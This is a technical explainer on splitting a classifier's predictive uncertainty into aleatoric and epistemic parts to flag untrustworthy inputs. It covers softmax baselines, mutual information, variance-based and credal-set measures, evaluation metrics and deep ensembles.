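# Splitting a Classifier's Uncertainty to Flag Inputs It Should Not Trust

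## What a warning from a classifier has to catch

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, or chest scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers for images and text are now deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They return an answer for every input, including inputs unrelated to those examples. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a number that is high when the answer should not be trusted. One popular version splits this number into a part due to the data (aleatoric) and a part due to gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic), and flags the input when the epistemic part is high.

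### From an input to a probability

For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and there is no option for "none of these", so a picture that belongs to no class still has the full 100% divided among the existing classes, not necessarily evenly. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 5 and 2 give the first class 95%, and so do logits of −4 and −7, even though the second pair could be read as evidence against both classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell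 cars from trucks. It may classify a picture of a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

The natural first warning is a low softmax confidence, which is the highest of the class probabilities. The network already computes it, and a low value means that no class stands out. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for catching both wrong answers and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. The percentages were badly misleading if taken at face value. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on the test digits it got wrong. Right answers tended to score even higher, though, so ranking inputs by confidence was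 still useful.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline score as still hard to surpass. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the baseline with methods from four research fields and found none that beat it across a realistic range of failures. A more elaborate warning therefore has to improve on this baseline enough to justify its added complexity.

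A warning based on a classifier's reported uncertainty can miss confident errors, which are wrong predictions with low reported uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) includes two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that a strong network misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and "stone wall" with 88%. A threshold that accepts ordinary answers at 80% confidence would also accept these errors.

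### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if one knew the true probability of every outcome, as in their example of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better information could reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail has the same fifty-fifty odds, but a dictionary would settle the question. An image classifier faces aleatoric uncertainty when a picture is so blurred that it fits two classes, and epistemic uncertainty when a clear picture shows something the training set hardly covers.

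A single probability cannot show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. The probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and averaging over every possible bias gives the same value for a coin whose bias is unknown. To distinguish these cases, a method needs a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the possible probabilities. This distribution has a sharp peak at one half for the fair coin and is flat for the unknown one. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, compares the uncertainty of the averaged prediction with the average uncertainty of the plausible models' individual predictions.

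Whether the split is useful depends on what the user can do next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter for a system that must answer at once. It matters when someone can refuse to answer, wait or look for more information. According to a CREATIS-MYRIAD tutorial on medical imaging, a clinician can take high aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that the case is ambiguous and that another kind of test might clear it up, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to set the prediction aside and add such cases to the training data.

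The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which mean roughly "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge", are much older than machine learning. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces early uses in machine learning to Lawrence in 2012 and to *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014), which tested a medical classifier on data about patients with chest pain. For each patient, the classifier returned four numbers that add up to one: support for the positive class, support for the negative class, an aleatoric degree and an epistemic degree. The epistemic degree is high when both diagnoses remain plausible, meaning that each gets a high probability from some model that fits the data well. The aleatoric degree is high when neither diagnosis is plausible in this sense, because every well-fitting model puts the patient near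 fifty-fifty.

The distinction spread through deep learning after Kendall and Gal published *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They opened with a fatal crash in May 2016, the first involving an assisted driving system. By their account, the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argued that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that mistake, it might have made a better decision and likely avoided the disaster. This was a conjecture, as their experiments used other systems and data.

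In one of those experiments, they trained a network to label every pixel of a road scene, using a quarter, half and then all of the training images. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.00196 to 0.00166 to 0.00136 as the training data grew, but rose to 0.0118 when the network trained on all the images was tested on indoor scenes. They concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations unlike any in training, and that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on such inputs. The claim about aleatoric uncertainty fits their depth-estimation results better than their road-scene results, where aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled on indoor scenes, from 0.111 to 0.264.

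Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as irreducible, but whether it can be reduced also depends on which features are measured. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two infections using only body temperature, and both produce fevers of 39 degrees. Data from more patients will not reduce the uncertainty at that temperature, so it is aleatoric. Adding a blood test that distinguishes the infections removes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two overlapping clouds of data that separate once a second feature is measured. They add that the extra feature tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger problem needs more data to learn.

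What counts as aleatoric also depends on the choice of model. If a straight line is too simple for the pattern in the data, some error will remain however much data is collected. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school of thought that calls this remaining error aleatoric, because no model in that family can remove it, and another that does not, because a better family would. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more quantities than two words can distinguish. For a warning, "aleatoric" makes sense only once someone has fixed the measurements and the family of models.

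### Inputs that deserve distrust

The simplest bad case is an ambiguous input, such as the blurred picture above. Ambiguous inputs may come from the same source as the training data, and even a perfect model would get some of them wrong.

A rare input is one with few similar examples in the training data. In one set of depth images, Kendall and Gal found higher epistemic uncertainty on people, who seldom appeared in training. The classifier could learn such cases from more examples, so they fit the textbook account of epistemic uncertainty well.

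In covariate shift, an input's appearance has changed but its correct label is still on the classifier's list. Jaeger and colleagues include image corruptions such as noise, scans from a different machine or hospital, and unseen varieties of a known class, such as a breed of ape missing from the training pictures. Classifiers can still label these inputs correctly, but some fail on a change that others handle well.

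With a new-class shift, by contrast, every class the classifier can choose is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is a new class in a familiar setting and a photograph of a house number is a new class in an unrelated one. One might expect the house number to be easier to notice.

Finally, someone may alter an input on purpose to make the classifier fail. These adversarial examples can look harmless to a person. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier correctly marked as negative, but marked as positive after a single "this" was changed to "that". Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish this case from ordinary covariate shift by the malicious intent behind it. Because of that intent, an attacker who knows about the warning can try to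 suppress it as well.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

Anyone who builds a warning has to decide whether it should flag predictions that are likely to be wrong, inputs unlike the training data, or cases where more data would help. Papers on uncertainty often switch between these goals, but a score that works well for one can be useless for the others. The prediction for the ambiguous picture, for example, may well be wrong, yet the picture resembles the training data and more examples would not make it any clearer.

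Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should aim at the first question, because wrong answers do the harm. They use brightened photographs to show how this differs from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Their network was right on 93.7% of the original photographs and 80.4% of those at the second of four brightness levels. There is no obvious brightness at which a photograph becomes OOD. If the second-level photographs count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector will reject about four right answers for every wrong one it stops. It will also miss every error on familiar-looking photographs. The first two questions are nearly the same only for new classes, since the network always gets an input from a new class wrong.

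Li and colleagues make a related criticism of uncertainty scores. Such a score measures whether the model is unsure which of the known labels to assign, not whether the input comes from another distribution. The model can have no doubt about the label for the dog among the trucks, even though the dog is OOD.

Safety engineers also ask whether the operating conditions, such as weather and lighting, are ones the system was designed for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies a camera system that finds the runway while an aircraft lands, distinguishes monitors that check these conditions from monitors that look for unfamiliar data or for abnormal behaviour of the model. The aircraft's other instruments can be used to check some of these conditions without an uncertainty score.

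Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would reduce. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can contradict the usual measure, mutual information. The proof rests on a small example that can be pictured as two clinics. All the training data come from clinic A, where the label of each case is a coin flip. At clinic B every case has the same label, fixed once by a hidden toss of a fair coin. A single case from B would reveal the label there, but the model trains only on cases from A, and even a million more of those would leave the odds at fifty-fifty. Mutual information nonetheless classes all the uncertainty about B as epistemic.

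A defender of the textbook definition can reply that data from clinic B would help. Young accepts this, but then whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. This matters less for a warning, because a flag on a case from clinic B would be correct. The mistake would be to respond by collecting another year of records from clinic A.

### Measuring a warning

Three measures recur in the experiments. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions. Two are wrong, with uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.3, and three are right, with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

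AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random case that deserves a flag above a random case that does not. The example has six pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in five of them, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits and 0.87 on a harder set with a hundred kinds of object. An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which cases the score was supposed to flag, because the same score can have very different AUROCs for errors and for OOD inputs.

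It also doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are. If 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, a threshold that flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones produces 90 useful flags and 990 false alarms.

In selective prediction, a classifier may abstain, and coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. If it abstains above an uncertainty of 0.4, it answers three of the five cases above, a coverage of 60%, and one of those three answers is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduces coverage to 40% and leaves no errors. Risk is the error rate among the answers given. Coverage is uninformative without it, since a classifier can reach full coverage by never abstaining. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the risk over all thresholds, because this average reflects both how few errors the classifier makes and how reliably it gives them higher uncertainty than its correct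 answers.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 65 are, the classifier is overconfident by 15 points at that level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as accuracy improved. The remedy they favoured, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number, chosen on held-out data. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by two lowers the top probability from 67% to 51% without changing the predicted class. How well this works depends on how closely the held-out data match the inputs met in use. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that both calibration and accuracy deteriorate under distribution shift.

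Good calibration is not enough to make a classifier's confidence a useful warning either. A classifier that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for catching errors is 0.5, no better than chance, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

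## Computing the two kinds of uncertainty for one input

The standard split needs several models that all fit the training data but may disagree about a new input. They might be networks trained separately on the same examples. For a given input, model $m$ assigns probability $p_{m,k}$ to class $k$, and the average over all $M$ models is $\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}$.

### From entropy to a split

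Entropy measures the uncertainty in one set of class probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99/1 prediction has 0.08 bits, and a certain prediction has 0. With ten classes, the maximum entropy is 3.32 bits.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. For the aleatoric part, suppose someone knew which model was right. No doubt about the model would remain, only the entropy of that model's own prediction. Nobody does know, so the split uses the average of the models' entropies. The epistemic part is what is left over:

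$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

To see what $I$ contains, replace the $\bar p_k$ in front of the logarithm in $H(\bar p)$ by the average it stands for, and subtract the aleatoric part. The result is

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log_2 \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of model $m$ from the average, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so the epistemic part is zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities. $I$ is the mutual information between the model and the label, which is the average number of bits we would gain about which model is right by learning the true label.

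Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this formula to choose the examples whose labels would give the most information about a model's parameters. Calculating that information directly requires measuring entropy over a huge parameter space and updating the model for every possible label. Mutual information is symmetric, so they could get the same number from the entropies of the class predictions, which are easy to compute. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), because the score is highest where the models make confident but conflicting predictions. Choosing examples by total uncertainty instead can keep selecting noisy cases, where another label adds little information about the parameters.

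In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) called the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for models that predict a number rather than a class. On a toy problem with unevenly spread data, the epistemic part was highest where data were scarce, while total uncertainty did not pick out those regions. They then used each measure to choose new training data. On a simulated system with complicated noise, choosing by the epistemic part gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, against 0.57 for total uncertainty. On another problem the two rules did about equally well. Both papers used mutual information to choose data, so using it to decide whether to trust an answer needs separate evidence.

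### Three predictions in bits

Three two-class cases show what the split can and cannot distinguish.

| Case | Models' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | all 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagreement | half 99/1, half 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Shared mistake | all 99/1, but the second class is correct | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

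Shared doubt and disagreement have the same averaged prediction, so softmax confidence and total uncertainty can't tell them apart, but mutual information, the epistemic part, can. A warning meant to catch likely errors should flag both cases, since a 50/50 prediction is wrong about half the time. Total uncertainty already flags both, while mutual information alone would miss the shared doubt. Mutual information is the better score when a flag should mean that the model lacks knowledge.

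None of the three numbers reveals the shared mistake, because they are computed from the models' outputs alone, without the correct label. If four of five models instead give 99/1 and the fifth gives 1/99, total uncertainty is 0.73 bits, of which 0.65 is epistemic. The warning therefore depends on at least one plausible model disagreeing where the others are wrong.

The number of models also limits the epistemic estimate. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that a set of separately trained networks usually has five to ten members, because each takes a lot of computation to train. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the epistemic part cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models or of classes, whichever is smaller.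 With five models and a hundred classes, it can reach at most 2.32 bits, although total uncertainty can reach 6.64. Even below this limit, the estimate is on average lower than an unlimited number of models would give.

Comparing the two parts of a very confident prediction's uncertainty is a poor guide to where that uncertainty comes from. Suppose four of five models are completely certain of the first class and the fifth gives it 99%. Total uncertainty is 0.021 bits, of which 0.016 counts as aleatoric and only 0.005 as epistemic, even though the uncertainty arises only because one model differs slightly from the rest. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that no other set of five predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic part. With $N$ models, the two parts constrain each other in this way whenever the aleatoric part is below $1/N$ bits, which is 0.2 for five models.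 Using more models shrinks this range but takes more computation.

### Complete ignorance gets a low score

Wimmer and colleagues object to the measures themselves, regardless of how many models are used. They list properties that any such measure should have and show that the entropy split lacks some of them. One of the listed properties is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner has no information.

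Take two classes and a learner with no idea of the probability $\theta$ of the first. The usual way to express this is a uniform second-order distribution, in which every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The averaged prediction is 50/50, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average entropy over all values of $\theta$:

$$\int_0^1 H(\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72$$

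That leaves 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. So for a learner that has seen no data, the split attributes most of the uncertainty to chance. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the probability is on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 1$, even though the learner has then narrowed the possibilities to two, each of which makes the outcome certain. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. A warning threshold of 0.5 bits would therefore flag the disagreement in the table but not complete ignorance.

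They also require that epistemic uncertainty stay the same when the second-order distribution moves without changing shape. Mutual information fails this requirement too. If $\theta$ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, the epistemic part is 0.04 bits, but if it is uniform between 0.45 and 0.85, an equally wide range, the epistemic part is 0.08 bits.

Mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, must rise when the second-order distribution spreads out around the same mean. Total uncertainty stays the same because the mean does, while the average entropy falls because entropy is concave. In another mistaken criticism, Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, but the mean in their example moves from 0.7 to 0.5. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this criticism.

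Wimmer and colleagues then question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before the classifier has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum value, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the labels are noisy. They argue that this difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

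Their experiments showed a related problem. Adding training data does not change how noisy a dataset is, so they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the training set grew. In three of four cases it started high and fell. They also made the data noisier by shrinking the images, for example to 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric part rose, but in most cases the epistemic part stayed low and nearly flat. The second result is weaker evidence against the split, because lost image detail is a fault in the data, and the aleatoric part did respond to it.

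The importance of the ignorance example depends on whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance. Taken literally, it describes someone who knows that all values of $\theta$ are equally common, and for that person 0.72 bits is the correct average of the noise that would remain. Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but suggest that a probability distribution may be the wrong way to express a lack of knowledge. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) also disputes one later addition to the list of requirements, arguing that a flat second-order distribution can still produce a well-calibrated predictor.

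### Variance, one class at a time

One repair keeps the second-order distribution and changes the measure. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and measure uncertainty by variance:

$$\underbrace{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

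Adding up the values for each class gives one figure for the whole input. In the disagreement case, total uncertainty is 0.50, of which 0.48 is epistemic. The epistemic part is zero in both the shared doubt and shared mistake cases.

The epistemic part now depends only on how far the models spread, so shifting the distribution without changing its shape leaves it unchanged. The ignorance example hardly improves, since for a uniform $\theta$ one third of the variance is epistemic, compared with 28% of the entropy. The epistemic part is still largest for a learner who is sure that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic measure does not meet this requirement, and they call the requirement controversial.

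They also give a reason for adding the parts. They define total uncertainty as the smallest loss a forecaster can expect without knowing the true probabilities, and aleatoric uncertainty as the loss that would remain if the forecaster knew them. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from not knowing, so the two parts add up to the total by definition. Using squared error as the loss gives the variance formula, and using logarithmic loss gives the entropy formula. This answers the complaint that the sum has no justification, but the aleatoric part is still an average over the learner's beliefs, which may be wrong.

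A separate uncertainty figure for each class can show which classes need more data. Sale and colleagues trained a set of networks on body scans from patients with three kinds of cancer and from people without tumours. For one patient, the epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. An expert could then label more examples of only those two diseases, which a single overall figure would not have identified.

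The variance measure meets more of the formal requirements than mutual information does, but in these tests it worked about equally well as an overall warning. With networks trained on pictures of clothing, mutual information separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.895, and the variance measure with 0.882. With networks trained on small colour photographs and tested against house numbers, the AUROCs were 0.760 and 0.761, respectively.

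*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates mutual information by a sum over the classes, where each class contributes its variance divided by twice its average probability. With the same variance, a class with an average probability of 1% contributes fifty times as much as one with 50%. This weighting helps when the rare class is the dangerous one. The drawback is that the score again depends on where the distribution lies as well as on its spread.

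### Sets of probabilities

A more radical repair drops the weights over possible probabilities and uses a credal set, which is a set of probability vectors that the learner considers possible, without ranking them by likelihood. If the learner knows a coin is fair, the set of possible probabilities of heads contains only 1/2. It contains every value from 0 to 1 when the learner knows nothing about the coin. This removes the ambiguity of the uniform distribution, because knowing that all biases are equally common is now represented differently from knowing nothing.

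Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, compare two ways of turning such a set into numbers. Both take the highest entropy of any vector in the set, the upper entropy, as total uncertainty. One way uses the lowest entropy as the aleatoric part and the difference as the epistemic part. The other computes the epistemic part directly, with the generalized Hartley measure:

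$$GH(Q) = \sum_A m_Q(A) \log_2 |A|$$

The sum runs over all groups $A$ of classes in the credal set $Q$. The weight $m_Q(A)$ is the probability that the set assigns to the group as a whole without dividing it among the members. With two classes, if the probability of the first lies between $a$ and $b$, then the first has at least $a$ and the second at least $1-b$. The remaining $b-a$ could belong to either, and the measure equals $b-a$ bits. Complete ignorance scores 1, the maximum, and any single known probability scores 0, as Wimmer and colleagues asked. The shared mistake still scores 0, because models that agree produce a set with one member.

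If a set is built from the lowest and highest prediction, a single bad model can cause a flag. When 99 models give 99/1 and one gives 1/99, the set is as wide as if the models were evenly split, although mutual information is only 0.06 bits. Shaker and Hüllermeier avoid this problem by letting each model's weight, before the data are taken into account, vary only between half and twice its equal share. The credal set holds all the resulting averages. If the models fit the training data equally well, an even split between 99/1 and 1/99 gives a range from about 0.26 to 0.75, while one disagreeing model in a hundred gives a range less than 0.02 wide. The factor of two has to be chosen, and the two researchers simply took it as a default.

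One test of these measures used random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on standard tabular datasets and let the classifier abstain on its most uncertain cases. Total uncertainty worked equally well with credal sets and with the entropy split. The generalized Hartley measure seemed to beat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the lowest entropy seemed to beat the average entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Measuring each part directly worked better than subtracting the other part from the total, since highest entropy minus lowest entropy and highest entropy minus the Hartley measure both did poorly.

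The Hartley measure also has some theoretical support. According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), it meets all six requirements in a list drawn from earlier work on credal sets, while the difference between upper and lower entropy fails one. However, the Hartley measure takes more computation because it requires the lowest probability of every group of classes, which means 1,024 groups for ten classes and about a million for twenty.

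Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the broader case for sets in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the deck is standard, but an unknown deck may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. A Bayesian has to spread belief over the possible decks before seeing a card, and that choice can influence the results for a long time when data are scarce. The resulting belief may also look the same whether it reflects weak evidence or none. Manchingal and colleagues want a learner to start from complete ignorance and let data reduce it, using credal sets, probability intervals or random sets, which assign probabilities to groups of classes.

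They compared four such methods with four Bayesian and ensemble methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The set-based methods were better at detecting OOD inputs and were both highly accurate and well calibrated. The methods differed in training as well as in how they represent uncertainty, so the comparison does not show that the sets alone caused the gain. Manchingal and colleagues also acknowledge that working with sets can require a lot of computation, that the field has no accepted metric for comparing the different kinds of prediction, and that it is not yet known whether the approach scales to the largest models.

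### Starting from the decision

All these repairs keep the two categories. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace them because each word covers too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after unlimited training data, or the average entropy of predictions from models that are plausible given the current data. "Epistemic" can mean uncertainty about the parameters, the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, or mutual information. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

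One proposal defines uncertainty in terms of the decision someone has to make and the loss from each mistake. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, calculated with the model's own probabilities. This is the variance if the task is to state a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. The definition also justifies the baseline warning, because when the task is to name a class and every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is one minus the softmax confidence.

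Unequal losses can reverse the ranking. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, the doctor should treat, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a chance of 1 in 21, about 5%, treating and dismissing both have an expected loss of 0.95, the highest possible when the doctor chooses the better option. Entropy puts these patients in the opposite order, with 1 bit for the first and 0.28 bits for the second, so a warning based on entropy would rank the harder decision as safer.

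On this view, the reducible part of uncertainty is how much the loss is expected to fall when new data arrive. It depends on the loss, on how the model learns and on where the data come from, so it has no single value for a given input. Young's two clinics are an extreme case, because more records from one clinic do not change the uncertainty about the other.

Mutual information is at best an estimate of this reducible part, and Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the estimate can be far off. For example, the coin of unknown bias has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Endless tosses would remove the whole bit of uncertainty if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 is an average over all possible coins, weighted by the learner's beliefs, and it may not be close to the true value for the actual coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in models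 simple enough for exact calculation. The errors arose because a model that had seen little data simulated future data poorly, and they shrank as the model saw more. In some earlier experiments with small training sets, including one by Wimmer and colleagues, treating all of the total uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

Mutual information is nevertheless good at choosing which examples to label, and often better than total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that it tracks how much information the next label will give about the model's parameters. In their simple models, it estimated that quantity more accurately than it estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty. Success at choosing training data is therefore weak evidence that mutual information measures how much of an input's uncertainty further data would remove.

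### The defenders' reply

The two kinds of uncertainty can behave differently when they are measured separately. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then a class. The system learns aleatoric uncertainty separately and takes epistemic uncertainty from the variance among models. Epistemic uncertainty followed prediction errors, and aleatoric uncertainty followed ambiguity in the input. Correcting the most uncertain concepts by hand also had different effects depending on which score was used to pick them. Like Shaker and Hüllermeier's result, this supports measuring the two kinds in different ways, but it is weaker evidence about the entropy split.

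Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, offer a theoretical defence. They accept that uncertainty should follow from a loss, and show that the familiar measures do. Suppose one of the plausible models generates a label, and the penalty is the logarithmic loss of that label under the true probabilities $p$. The penalty is large when the model expects labels that rarely occur in reality. On average it splits into three parts:

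$$\text{expected penalty} = \underbrace{D(\bar p \,\|\, p)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Replacing the logarithmic loss with squared error gives the variance measures. Alamri and colleagues conclude that the rival measures belong to different losses and do not contradict each other, so the user needs to choose a loss, which then determines the measures.

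They acknowledge that, under this defence, the same disagreement between models counts as epistemic if only one of them will be deployed, but as part of the predictor's own entropy if the average of all of them will be. No formula is therefore epistemic in itself. The defence also doesn't restore the textbook meaning of "epistemic", since Young's proof still shows that mutual information is not always the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove. It supports only the narrower claim that mutual information is the part of the expected loss that comes from disagreement among the models someone has chosen to consider.

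The bias term also measures the shared mistake. Suppose every model gives the two classes probabilities of 99% and 1%, while the true probabilities are 1% and 99%. The aleatoric part is 0.08 bits, the epistemic part is 0 and the bias is 6.5 bits. Computing the bias requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a new input, so developers have to look for such errors beforehand by testing the classifier on labelled data similar to the inputs it will receive in use.

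## Choosing a method that estimates the model's uncertainty

The entropy split needs several plausible models or a second-order distribution, and an ordinary classifier provides neither. Bayesian inference would in principle provide both. It starts with a prior belief about the network's weights and assigns each possible setting of them a probability, based on that belief and how well the setting fits the training data. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is too large to compute for a network with millions of weights. Most of the methods below approximate the posterior or replace it with something that takes less computation, while the distance and density methods do not need it.

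### Training the network several times

A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture and training data that differ only in the random choices of the training procedure.

1. Choose the number of networks $M$, usually between five and ten.
2. Train each network on the full training set with its own random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. Run the new input through all $M$ networks and average their class probabilities. The class with the highest average is the answer.
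4. Apply the entropy split to the $M$ sets of probabilities. The mutual information is the epistemic score.

The main drawback of an ensemble is its training time. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) needed about 3 hours to train a single network on ImageNet and about 25 hours for ensembles of ten, as they report in *probly*, a paper on a software package and benchmark of that name. An ensemble of ten also needs ten forward passes, or computations from input to output, for each answer instead of one. These can run in parallel if the hardware allows.

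Ensembles rest on the assumption that the networks agree where the training data settle the answer and differ elsewhere. For infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, theory gives the variance among the members exactly. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, build on this formula:

$$V(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of training inputs, and $k$ measures how similar two inputs are in their effect on the network's weights. With one training example, and every input having a similarity of 1 to itself, a new input with a similarity of 0.9 to the example has a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has a variance of 0.99. The formula does not use the training labels, so in this idealised case disagreement between members measures only distance from the training inputs. Zanger and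 colleagues trained a single network to predict this variance in one pass. On small images of clothing, digits and letters, the network detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as real ensembles and sometimes better.

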